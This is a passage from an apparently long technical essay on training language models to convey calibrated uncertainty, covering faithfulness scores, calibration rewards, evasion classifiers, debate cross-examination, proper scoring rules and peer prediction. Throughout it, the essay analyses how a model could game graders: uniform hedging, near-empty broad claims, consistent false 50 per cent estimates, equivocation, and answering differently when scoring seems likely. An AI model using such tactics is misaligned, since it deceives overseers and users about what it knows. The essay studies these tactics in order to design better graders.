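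Liu and colleagues measure this in three steps. First, a judge model splits an answer into assertions and rates how decisively the answer states each one, from 0 to 1. The model then answers the same question 20 more times, and the judge checks whether each new answer supports the assertion. Support counts as 1, contradiction as 0 and an answer that does neither as 0.5. The average is the model's confidence in the assertion. Finally, they compute a faithfulness score for the answer:

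$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

Here $A_n$ is the $n$th of the answer's $N$ assertions, dec is the assertion's decisiveness and conf is the model's confidence in it. Suppose a model writes that employment "may have fallen", and the judge rates this 0.4 for decisiveness. If 17 of the 20 further answers support a fall and 3 contradict it, the model's confidence is 0.85, and the answer scores 0.55 because the model hedged more than its other answers warrant.

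For each model, Liu and colleagues average these scores so that every level of confidence counts equally. The 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 without special instructions, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple requests to express uncertainty. The researchers then had a language model write longer instructions, which describe the answering model's task as knowing how reliable its own knowledge is and give examples of hedging language. On one set of factual questions, these instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. People preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request 83 per cent of the time.

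Methods meant to make a model's confidence match its accuracy did not solve the separate problem of making its wording convey that confidence. One of them lowered GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score on the same questions from 0.57 to 0.13.

An evasive model could exploit this averaging. When every level of confidence counts equally, a model that always writes with full decisiveness differs from its actual confidence by 0.5 on average, so it scores 0.5. A model that hedges every assertion to a decisiveness of exactly 0.5 differs by only 0.25 on average, so it scores 0.75. That equals GPT-4o-mini's score with the longer instructions, even though the hedging model's wording carries no information about its confidence.

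Much of GPT-4o-mini's improvement may have come from hedging more, since instructions that described only hedging language, without the part about self-knowledge, had already raised its score to between 0.68 and 0.69. This doesn't mean that it was hedging uniformly, but a grader should also check the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which a uniform hedge can't raise.

The test has other weaknesses when the aim is to detect evasion:

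- A model that always asserts "the effects depend on local conditions" would support that sentence in all 20 further answers. It states the sentence decisively and is confident of it, so the answer scores 1.
- If the further answers are all vague, they neither support nor contradict a claim about employment. The model's confidence then comes out at 0.5, whatever it would say if it had to choose.
- Liu and colleagues leave out answers that avoid the question, because there is nothing to rate. These were at most 5 per cent of answers on their factual questions, but there could be many more on disputed ones.

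A grader can address all three by requiring the further answers to give a yes or no to a specific question, such as whether total employment fell by more than 1 per cent. Even then, the model could look certain only because training taught it to repeat the answer that graders favour, which it would give 20 times out of 20.

### What the uncertainty depends on

Someone who has weighed the evidence can usually explain why they are uncertain. For example, they might write, "The comparison covers only two years, and I'd be more confident with five." Readers can't learn what is missing from "More research is needed," because it applies to every unsettled question.

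A grader can check part of such an explanation without knowing the answer. Suppose a model gives a 25 per cent chance that employment fell by more than 1 per cent. It adds that a new payroll study would raise this to 55 per cent if the study found losses and lower it to 10 per cent if it found none. Let $p$ be the chance that the study finds losses. The present estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones:

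$$0.25 = 0.55p + 0.10(1-p)$$

This gives $p = 1/3$. The grader can then ask a fresh copy of the model how likely the study is to find losses. If the copy answers "two-thirds", the present estimate should be 40 per cent, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong or insincere. The grader can also give another copy an invented result from such a study and see whether its estimate moves to about 55 per cent.

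This test only works if the model can give consistent probabilities, and many honest people would fail it on their first attempt. A small discrepancy is weak evidence of evasion. Answering "hard to say" whatever result the grader supplies is stronger evidence.

A model can learn to produce plausible conditions for changing its answer, just as it learns to hedge. It might give as its only condition a randomised trial across dozens of regions, which nobody will run. A model whose actual estimate is 80 per cent can also state 50 per cent and work out conditional estimates to match. This test therefore mainly catches careless evasion.

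### Follow-up questions

Follow-up questions are the usual way to pin down an evasive speaker, but a skilled one can adapt each reply to the last question. Researchers encountered this problem in AI debate, a proposed supervision method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, describes how a dishonest debater could equivocate, choosing what a claim meant only after the opponent had attacked it.

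Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to later arguments, so it can't choose its meaning to escape them.

The same approach works for a single answer. If a model writes that the rise "cost jobs", a grader can make two copies of the model at that point. It asks one copy whether the claim would be false if total employment had risen, and the other whether a single dismissal would be enough to make it true. If the claim was about total employment, the first copy should answer yes and the second no. If the first answers no and the second yes, the claim had the weaker meaning, and the grader can score it as almost empty. If the copies' answers imply different meanings, the original claim had no settled meaning.

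Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's project reported that cross-examination can fail when a debater presents a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. If one of 50 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, each step is 98 per cent likely to be right. The debater can answer every question about the steps sincerely, and the conclusion may still be false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), where one system breaks a claim into parts and the other has to give each part a probability. Their guarantee holds only if tiny errors in those probabilities would not change the conclusion.

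Comparing copies of a model also can't expose vagueness that they all share. If every copy replies that it couldn't be more specific, the grader learns that the model is consistent, but an ignorant model would be equally consistent. The grader learns more by asking the model to choose between definite options than by asking it to elaborate.

How the grader asks also matters, because models often change their answers when challenged. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine recent models gave verdicts on matters such as whether a text was toxic, and then faced objections. Some objections expressed mild doubt, and others claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. On tasks with known answers, 56 to 63 per cent of the changes under scripted objections moved away from the correct verdict. The share rose to 70 per cent when another model wrote objections to suit the conversation.

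Those models were acting as judges, but a model answering a user may well behave similarly. If it abandons an estimate when asked "Are you sure?", it may have given the estimate sincerely and dropped it only to go along with the user. "Do you mean total employment or youth employment?" is a better follow-up because it doesn't hint at which answer the user wants.

### Classifiers for evasive answers

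Questioning every answer is slow, so a developer might prefer a program that recognises evasion from the text. A competition in SemEval, a regular series of language-processing contests, tested such programs on political interviews. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes the data as 3,756 question-and-answer pairs from White House interview transcripts between 2006 and 2023, plus a further set for the final ranking.

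Each system had to sort answers into three classes. A clear reply gives the requested information explicitly, an ambivalent one allows more than one interpretation, and a clear non-reply openly declines, claims ignorance or asks for clarification. A second part of the competition divided these into nine labels.

Systems were scored by macro F1, which combines how often a system is right when it uses a label with how many of that label's answers it finds, then averages over the labels so that rare ones count as much as common ones. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Syed and Pedersen, 2026) reports that the best of about 40 teams scored 0.89 on the three classes and the average was 0.70. A system that labeled every answer ambivalent would score about 0.27. Human annotators agreed at 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

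The nine labels were much harder. Tan and Thien (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, placed eighth of 33 teams with 0.56. Their results for each label, from their best system on a separate set of 308 answers, show where the difficulty lies:

| Class | Label | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | 0.73 |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | 0.31 |
| Ambivalent | General | 0.32 |
| Ambivalent | Partial | 0.13 |
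| Ambivalent | Dodging | 0.30 |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | 0.31 |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | 0.72 |
| Clear non-reply | Claiming ignorance | 0.82 |
| Clear non-reply | Asking for clarification | 1.00 |

The system recognised open refusals and admissions of ignorance fairly well, but did badly on every label for answers that only seem to respond. It identified 19 per cent of the dodges and mistook 42 per cent of the implicit answers for explicit ones. Tan and Thien suggest that it often treated an answer as direct because it stayed on topic. The labels themselves are also open to argument. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) explains that each test answer has three independently assigned evasion labels, and that the official scoring accepts a match with any of them.

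Errors on the three classes follow the same pattern. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) describes a system that took second place with a score of 0.85, and analyses the errors of a related version built on a different model. Of that version's 76 errors, 42 were ambivalent answers labelled as clear, and 22 were clear answers labelled as ambivalent. Only two were confusions between clear replies and open refusals.

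Syed and Pedersen's classifier made many of its mistakes because of words that sound definite or tentative. It tended to classify "We have increased funding, but we need to study the impact further" as a clear reply because the sentence opens with a definite claim. It tended to classify "I believe we will consider raising funds" as ambivalent because of the tentative wording, although the annotators had labelled that kind of answer clear. A reader could reasonably call the second example ambivalent too, since agreeing to consider something is not much of a commitment.

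By Kawada's numbers, such a classifier passes about 20 per cent of ambivalent answers as clear and marks about 28 per cent of clear ones as ambivalent. If it were used as a training reward, it would penalise some clear answers, and the model would learn to produce whatever kind of ambivalent answer got through rather than an average sample of them. That would most likely be a confident, specific-sounding sentence that stays close to the topic.

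The competition's labels also describe how clear an answer is, not what the speaker knows, so a president who says "I don't know" gets the same label whether or not that is true. There is no label for a probability, so it's unclear how a system would treat "about 25 per cent". A classifier could help pick out replies for closer questioning, but it can't tell a speaker who lacks a view from one who is hiding it if it reads only the answer.

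### Counting hedges

A simpler program could count words such as "may", "perhaps" and "likely". Hedge counts are easy to compute and reproduce, and researchers use them to measure model behaviour. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, built a system that searches for patterns in what a model does and tests each one statistically. One of its tasks was to find when a model's replies contain no hedging words. Across all their tasks, earlier methods that relied on a language model's judgement often reported patterns that didn't hold up, with estimated false discovery rates of about 40 per cent or more. The new method is designed to keep the expected share of false findings below 10 per cent.

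That makes a finding about hedging words more trustworthy, but the finding is still about words. The number of hedges and the presence of a committed claim vary independently:

| Answer about the region | Hedging words | Committed claim about employment? |
|---|---|---|
| "It fell by 2 per cent." | 0 | Yes |
| "It probably fell, perhaps by 1 to 2 per cent." | 2 | Yes |
| "Minimum wages affect employment through several channels." | 0 | No |
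| "It may have fallen, or it may have risen." | 2 | No |

If a reward deducted marks for each hedge, the third answer would score as well as the first and better than the second. Training on that reward would remove words that show how confident the model is, but it would not discourage generalities that contain no hedges.

A judge model can consider the whole answer, which avoids some of these mistakes. *Jagged Judges* applies an existing five-point scale, from most direct to most hedging, to replies on political topics. When the researchers asked the nine judges again or made trivial changes to the prompt, fewer than 1 per cent of the hedging verdicts changed. But between 11 and 72 per cent changed when the judges faced objections, depending on the kind of objection and the scale.

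The direction of the changes depended on the format. When judges had only two options, 87.5 per cent of the changed verdicts moved towards "hedging", compared with only about 28 per cent on the five-point scale. Graders used in training rarely face objections, so the instability matters less there than it would in an appeal. But the reversal suggests that the judges had no firm threshold for too much hedging.

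The scale isn't meant to distinguish calibrated uncertainty from evasion. An answer that scores 5 could be a fair summary of a divided literature or a way of avoiding the question. The researchers chose prompts that don't presuppose an opinion, such as a request to evaluate the evidence for and against a position, and they regard hedging as reasonable in reply. These prompts had no correct label to compare the verdicts with.

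A hedge count is more useful for tracking change. If the average number of hedges doubles during a training run while the questions stay the same, the developer has a reason to read the answers. The count wouldn't reveal a shift towards the confident generalities that current judges seem to favour, so the developer would also need to measure how many answers commit to a specific claim.

### When the question really is close to 50/50

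All of these tests are weakest when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the best estimate is a 50 per cent chance that total employment fell by more than 1 per cent. An honest model will answer "about 50 per cent", but so will a model whose internal estimate is 80 per cent and which has learned to stay in the middle. On this one question, the two models would get the same Brier score even if the true answer became known.

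Asking related questions can distinguish calibrated uncertainty from evasion. A model with a real estimate can usually give different probabilities for falls of different sizes. It might give an 80 per cent chance that employment fell at all, 50 per cent that it fell by more than 1 per cent and 20 per cent that it fell by more than 2 per cent. A model that answers 50 per cent by default will give the same answer to all three questions. Taken literally, those answers rule out a fall of 2 per cent or less, which is where most people would expect any fall to be.

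The grader can also find out what kind of 50 per cent it is. Evidence can be balanced because many good studies disagree or because no one has looked, and the two situations differ in how much one more study should matter. A textbook rule due to Laplace illustrates this. Assume that, before any studies, every possible long-run share of studies finding job losses is equally likely. After $n$ studies, $s$ of which found losses, the chance that the next one will is

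$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

With no studies, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the next study will find losses, and a single study that finds them raises it to 2/3. With 12 studies split evenly, the probability is also 1/2, but one more that finds losses raises it only to 8/15, or about 53 per cent. Real studies vary in quality and share data, so nobody should apply the rule mechanically. Still, one ordinary study should change the answer of a model that said there was no evidence, but not of one that said the literature was large and evenly divided.

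A capable model could learn to give a coherent set of false answers centred on 50 per cent. These would pass the tests on neighbouring questions and new evidence, so the grader couldn't detect the deception from those answers alone. The grader would need other evidence, such as how the model answers in a setting where caution earns no reward. A probe of the model's internal activations might also help, although Bottman and Oblomkov could check theirs against puzzles with known solutions, which disputed questions lack.

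A grader will sometimes be unable to tell whether a model that answers "about 50 per cent" is uncertain or hiding a view, so it has to choose which mistake to risk. If it marks down every estimate near 50 per cent, honest models will learn to say 65 or 35. If it gives "about 50 per cent" the same score as "there are considerations on both sides", they have no reason to give the number. The grader could reasonably accept the 50 per cent and give full marks only if the answer also says how likely a larger or smaller fall is, why the studies disagree, and which new finding would change the estimate most. A model that is hiding a view could supply all of that too, but it would have to keep several false estimates consistent instead of making up one.

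## Rewarding precision and confidence when the answer becomes known

Some questions that divide experts today will have an answer later. Economists may disagree about whether youth employment in the region will fall over the next year, but the statistics office will publish a figure a year from now. Other questions will never be answered directly but affect what people should expect to observe. Nobody will ever see what employment would have been without the wage rise, but if a payroll study is due next spring, someone who thinks the rise reduced employment should expect a different result from someone who thinks it didn't. In both cases a developer can ask the model for a forecast and later score it against what happened, so the reward no longer depends on what a grader believes.

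### Why an honest probability scores best

Developers often score such forecasts with the Brier score, with a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Suppose the model really gives an event the probability $p$ but states $q$. It loses $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't, so it expects an average reward of

$$-\left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. The model's expected reward is therefore highest when it states its real probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

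When the penalty is the squared gap between the reported probability $q$ and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), a model that gives an event a 25 per cent chance loses least on average by reporting 25 per cent. Its average loss is then 0.1875, compared with 0.25 if it hedges by reporting 50 per cent and about 0.23 if it overstates its confidence by reporting 5 per cent. If the penalty were the plain gap instead, the average loss would be $0.25 + 0.5q$, which is lowest when the model reports that the event is impossible.

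The proof holds for whatever event decides the score, so the score has to depend on what actually happened. If a model is 90 per cent confident that the rise reduced employment, but it is scored on graders' verdicts and 55 per cent of graders accept the claim, its best answer is 55 per cent. That answer accurately predicts the verdicts but misstates the model's confidence about employment.

The formula also penalises small departures from honesty only slightly. A model that assigns a probability of 80 per cent but reports 70 loses only 0.01. If another part of the reward adds even slightly more than that for sounding balanced, the model will move its forecasts towards 50 per cent.

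### Adding confidence to a reward for correct answers

In a method called RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards", Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence in it. They then add a Brier term to the usual reward for being correct:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the grader judges the answer correct and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the stated confidence. At 90 per cent confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10 per cent confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

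If an answer has probability $p$ of counting as correct and the model honestly states $p$, the average reward is $p - p(1-p)$, or $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be correct and honestly stating its probability.

The correctness term is essential. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, but its Brier score was perfect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse on four sets of questions.

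They also tested doubling the weight of the Brier term, which makes the average reward for honesty $2p^2 - p$. This is negative when $p$, the model's chance of being right, is below one half, so the model would then do better to write "Unknown" with zero confidence and get a reward of zero. On questions about supplied passages, a small model trained with the double weight got 53 per cent of easy questions and 10 per cent of hard ones right, compared with 63 and 21 per cent when trained with a reward for correctness alone. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of maths problems but barely changed on another. With the ordinary weight, accuracy on the passage questions stayed within about a percentage point of its level under the correctness reward.

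Damani and colleagues' main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The other six datasets cover general knowledge, science and maths.

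| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA (%) | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other sets (%) | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point. After RLCR, the model stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one 69 per cent of the time. Training on correctness alone gave 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

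MIT's own account, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, puts the reduction in calibration error at "up to 90 percent". That matches the result on HotpotQA, but on the six unfamiliar datasets the error fell by a little over half. The gain also varied between models. Qwen3 8B's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23 after training with RLCR, compared with 0.36 after training with the correctness reward.

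The researchers also compared RLCR with training that gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.31 when they told it to answer every question and state its confidence. A fixed reward for abstaining trains a model to judge only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold, while RLCR's Brier term trains it to distinguish 60 per cent confidence from 90.

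### When the model can choose a broader claim

Giving the answer most likely to be correct is good advice when the candidates are equally specific, such as two different years, but not when one candidate contains another, because the broader claim is always at least as likely to be true. For the earlier example of ten equally likely bands for youth employment, the table gives the average RLCR reward for a speaker with no evidence and for one who assigns a 60 per cent chance to the band from 2 to 2.5 per cent and spreads the rest evenly across the others. Both state their honest confidence, and the grader accepts any true claim.

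| Claim | Reward with no evidence | Reward with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "It fell by between 2 and 2.5 per cent" | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| "It fell by between 1 and 3 per cent" | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| "It fell" | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| "It fell, rose or stayed the same" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The empty claim earns full reward in both cases, so the informed speaker gains nothing by using the evidence. The same thing happens on a disputed question when the reward depends on whether graders accept the claim. If 55 per cent of graders accept that the minimum wage rise reduced employment, a model that says so can earn 0.30 on average. If 99 per cent accept that "minimum wages affect employment through several channels", a model that says this with 99 per cent confidence earns 0.98 and is perfectly calibrated, although it tells the reader almost nothing.

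This gap didn't affect the HotpotQA training because the grader there required an exact match with the reference answer. If the reference is "1879", the answer "in the 19th century" counts as wrong. But exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so developers often use a model as the judge, and many of these judges have looser rules.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) requires its judge to count an answer as correct even if it is less specific than the reference, provided that it "still correctly answers the question". This sensibly avoids penalising harmless differences in detail. If the question asks when something happened, the condition probably excludes "at some point in history", but "in the 1870s" might well pass.

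The rule creates no incentive to be vague in the researchers' own training, because they reward only the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be wrong. The model answers first, and the researchers treat that answer as fixed when they ask for the estimate. They then compare the estimate with one based on how much the model's sampled answers vary. If a developer used the same judge with RLCR, where the reward also shapes the answer, a model unsure of the year would gain by naming the decade.

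The judge in Jiang and colleagues' work on coarse claims is even more lenient, because the researchers chose not to penalise general answers. A model asked who wrote *The Great Gatsby* can reply "Somebody wrote it" and pass. Under RLCR, giving that reply with 100 per cent confidence would earn the maximum reward.

### Fixing the claim before asking for a probability

The simplest remedy is for the developer to write a definite proposition, such as "the statistics office's first estimate will show fewer people under 25 in work next March than this March", and have the model supply only a probability. The model can still give 50 per cent, but it can't replace the proposition with a safer one.

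*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that reads about a future event and gives one probability. Once the outcome is known, the model's reward is the negative Brier score. The strict version of the reward gives a missing forecast −1, the worst possible score. The softer version gives it −0.25, the score a 50 per cent forecast always gets.

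Even under the softer version, an honest model has no reason to withhold a forecast, because its average reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is never below −0.25. An overconfident model that says 90 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time averages −0.33. It would do better to give no forecast, and better still to lower its stated confidence to 60 per cent.

Training on outcomes has improved forecasts in several projects. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, gave Qwen3-32B only information available before each event and rewarded it after the event resolved. They report that its Brier score improved by 27 per cent and its calibration error halved. It also outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

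These results concern events with clear outcomes, so they don't show how the model would write about a dispute in prose. But a developer can break a dispute into several propositions, such as whether employment fell by each of several amounts. Each proposition gets its own proper score, so the model can't raise its total by giving them all the same safe answer unless it believes that answer.

### Scoring a range

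For a quantity, it may be more natural to ask for a range. A reward that pays whenever the range contains the outcome has the same flaw as RLCR with a lenient judge, since the widest range always wins. The interval score, a standard tool in statistics, charges for width as well. If the model gives a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $x$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the penalty is

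$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance from } x \text{ to the range})$$

The distance is zero if the range contains $x$. For an 80 per cent range, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each percentage point by which the range misses $x$ adds a penalty of 10.

Suppose one model predicts that youth employment will fall by between 1 and 3 per cent, and another predicts anything from a fall of 10 per cent to a rise of 5 per cent. The first range is 2 points wide and the second is 15. Lower penalties are better:

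| Published change | Penalty for the narrow range | Penalty for the wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of 1.8 per cent | 2 | 15 |
| Fall of 3.5 per cent | 7 | 15 |
| Fall of 5 per cent | 22 | 15 |

The narrow range misses a fall of 3.5 per cent but still scores better than the wide range that contains it. The narrow range scores worse only if it misses by more than 1.3 points.

The score also penalises ranges that are too narrow. If a model moves the upper end outwards by a small amount, the extra width always adds that amount to the penalty, but the move removes 10 times as much whenever the outcome lies above the range. The two effects balance on average when there is a 10 per cent chance of an outcome above the range, and the same is true at the lower end. The model therefore does best with a range that, by its own estimate, has an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome.

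The model's range should be wide if it knows little and narrow if it knows a lot. A model that admits it knows little loses more reward than one that knows a lot, but less than one that bluffs, as an honesty reward requires. However, the developer can't score "employment fell slightly" until the model gives two numbers for where "slightly" begins and ends.

### Being as specific as a chosen reliability allows

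Width is harder to measure for the many answers that are words or names. For these, a developer can use Jiang and colleagues' conformal linguistic calibration, which makes each claim only as broad as it must be to reach a chosen level of reliability.

The researchers tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for language models. Llama 3 8B answered each question 100 times, and GPT-4o wrote progressively broader claims to cover more of those answers. For a question about where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the claims widened from "Kiev" to "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine". The researchers set the required breadth on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy rose as the claims widened and stayed within the guaranteed range. It was close to the lower edge of that range, so the claims weren't much broader than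 the target required.

The pattern was the same on 4,289 items from Natural Questions, where the model was more accurate to begin with. The researchers also tried simply asking the model to make its claims less specific until it reached a given confidence level. It often replaced names with "someone" or "something", and its accuracy didn't match the level requested. Its claims were too specific when the level was high and more general than necessary when it was lower.

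Jiang and colleagues then trained a model to do the rewriting itself. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at each confidence level they show. For the birth date of a man named Miguel Díaz, it kept the full date when asked for a guess and gave only the year when asked to be somewhat confident. But a system that rewards only reliability can still produce an almost empty claim. When asked to be confident, the model wrote that Díaz was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

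Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use a score that puts a price on that loss. A wrong answer gets −1, no answer gets 0, and a correct answer gets more the further it narrows the possibilities. For dates, they start from a window of 1,000 years, so an answer with a remaining width of $\Omega$ years earns

$$G = \frac{\log(1000/\Omega)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

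An answer that gives the correct day earns 1, the correct year about 0.54, the correct decade 0.36 and the correct century 0.18. These scores are Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of content in bits, rescaled to a maximum of 1. A model that is certain of the year should add the day only if it is at least 77 per cent sure of the day.

Ellinger and Groh used this score only to evaluate models. For questions about when and where well-known people were born and died, they sampled 20 answers from each model and found the most specific value that at least 16 of the answers supported. They then trained the model to give that value directly, or to say "I don't know" if no value had that much support. They also trained on other kinds of question, using a test of whether the model could recognise the right answer. For comparison, they limited the precision of each untrained model's dates to the single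 level that gave the best score on the test, which was the century for the smallest model and the year for the others. Scores are multiplied by 100.

| Dates | Accuracy at fixed level (%) | Score at fixed level | Accuracy after training (%) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 87.1 | 3.4 | 56.0 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74.5 | 15.0 | 69.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.0 | 29.3 | 70.1 | 37.5 |
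| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 29.9 | 62.6 | 15.5 |

The fixed level is more accurate than the trained version for all four models. On the score that rewards information, the trained version does better for three, though only barely for the smallest. The exception is Gemma, whose score rose from −2.6 to 15.5 with training but rose further with the fixed level. On a different set of questions, Gemma's original answers won more comparisons than its answers after training, mostly where training had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

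On three further sets of questions, all four trained models were more likely to give a coarser answer than before where their original confidence was low, so they had not just become uniformly vaguer. An honesty reward should produce this behaviour, and small models appear able to learn it.

Both projects need questions with known answers. If a developer used trivia questions to set how broad the model's answers should be, the guarantee would not apply to labour economics, where the model's answers may agree with each other for different reasons. Resolved forecasts about regional employment would be a better basis.

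### What people want from an estimate

People also accept some error in exchange for a more informative answer. In *Graininess of Judgment under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people who knew the true figure to compare ranges. Participants often preferred a narrow range that just missed the figure to a much wider one that contained it. The interval score ranks estimates in a similar way, as in the example of the 3.5 per cent fall. This suggests that rewarding truth alone does not match what readers value, even when they care about accuracy.

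Human graders would not necessarily train a model to give well-chosen ranges, because on a disputed question they can't tell how far a range is from the true answer. If they still prefer narrow ranges, they will reward models for sounding precise whether or not the precision is justified.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities contain information. The researchers took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to the coarser categories that verbal expressions of likelihood imply, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the result didn't depend only on extreme probabilities or on events in the near future.

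Under a proper scoring rule based on squared error, rounding a well-founded estimate of 62 per cent to 50 adds 0.0144 to the forecaster's average penalty. Rounding would not do this damage if the forecaster's numbers were noise. A model that replaces "62 per cent" with "fairly likely" may therefore discard useful information, but a developer has to check this for the model in question, which could be done by rounding its resolved forecasts and seeing whether the average penalty rises.

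### Delay, false precision and what outcomes leave open

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes rewards based on outcomes as sparse and delayed. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports that forecasts generally improved over eight consecutive days of training on live questions, but daily training favours events that resolve quickly. The long-run effect of a minimum wage rise could take a decade to become clear, and the developer will have replaced the model many times by then.

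Developers can avoid the wait by using past events and hiding what happened. But the outcome may appear in the model's original training data or in a later article returned by a search tool. The model would then be rewarded for repeating the outcome and would learn to be more confident than is justified on new questions. *AlphaBet* (2026), which rewards a model for forecasts on a series of dates, explicitly assumes in its mathematical analysis that no such leak occurs.

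Training on outcomes can also cause false precision. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts may drift towards 0 or 100 per cent after enough training, and suggests stopping training early. Each event either happens or doesn't, so a model that sees the same questions repeatedly can learn their outcomes. The survey adds that rewarding one outcome can teach a model to write reasoning that makes the outcome look inevitable.

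GRPO's division by the standard deviation can add to the problem. Suppose a kind of event happens 70 per cent of the time and the model says 70 per cent. Under the Brier score, each event that happens pushes the forecast up with a strength proportional to 0.3, and each one that doesn't pushes it down with a strength proportional to 0.7. Over many events, the pushes cancel. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all the pushes about equally strong, so the 70 per cent that point up outweigh the 30 per cent that point down, and the forecast rises towards certainty. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both left the division out.

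A developer can also choose a proper reward that penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues tested a range of these and found that they generally shifted models in the intended direction. But with the most cautious one, accuracy on the easiest questions in one set of maths problems fell to 33 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the reward based on correctness alone.

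Even a perfect forecast settles only part of the dispute about the minimum wage. Next year's employment figure depends on interest rates, migration and many other factors, so a model could predict it well by extending recent trends, without estimating the effect of the wage rise. A forecast of what the payroll study will find is more relevant to that effect, but the finding also depends on the study's methods. A model might estimate that the rise reduced employment and still predict that the study will miss the effect. No outcome will settle whether higher pay justified the loss of 400 jobs.

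A model may also learn to give definite answers only when a question looks likely to be scored as a forecast. If one part of its training rewards calibrated forecasts and another rewards prose that graders can't fault, it could give a 25 per cent chance when asked for a number and write "the evidence is mixed" when asked the same question in conversation. A developer can test for this by asking both ways and checking whether the prose conveys the forecast.

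## Rewarding informative reports without an answer key

Many disputes never produce an outcome that a grader could score, but a grader can still compare what different parties report. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to do this called peer prediction. The grader pays each party for how much its report improves the prediction of another party's report, without anyone needing to know which report is true.

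### Why "it depends" earns nothing

Suppose two models, A and B, study different evidence about the minimum wage rise, and each concludes either that it reduced employment or that it didn't. Each conclusion is equally likely, and the models agree 80 per cent of the time. A predictor that hasn't heard from A gives B a 50 per cent chance of saying yes. If A says yes, the predictor raises this to 80 per cent. A's score compares the two predictions:

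$$\text{score}_A = \log_2\frac{P(\text{B's report} \mid \text{A's report})}{P(\text{B's report})}$$

When B agrees, A earns $\log_2(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.68 bits. When B disagrees, A loses 1.32 bits. An honest A therefore earns an average of $0.8 \times 0.68 - 0.2 \times 1.32$, or about 0.28 bits. If A always says "it depends", its answer doesn't help predict B's, so the prediction stays at 50 per cent and A earns zero every time.

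A can also report how good its evidence is. Suppose A's evidence is strong half the time and weak the other half. B agrees with A in 95 per cent of cases when A's evidence is strong and 65 per cent when it is weak. In the table below, B always states its conclusion and the predictor knows how A reports.

| What A reports | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Its conclusion, and whether its evidence is strong or weak | 0.39 |
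| Its conclusion | 0.28 |
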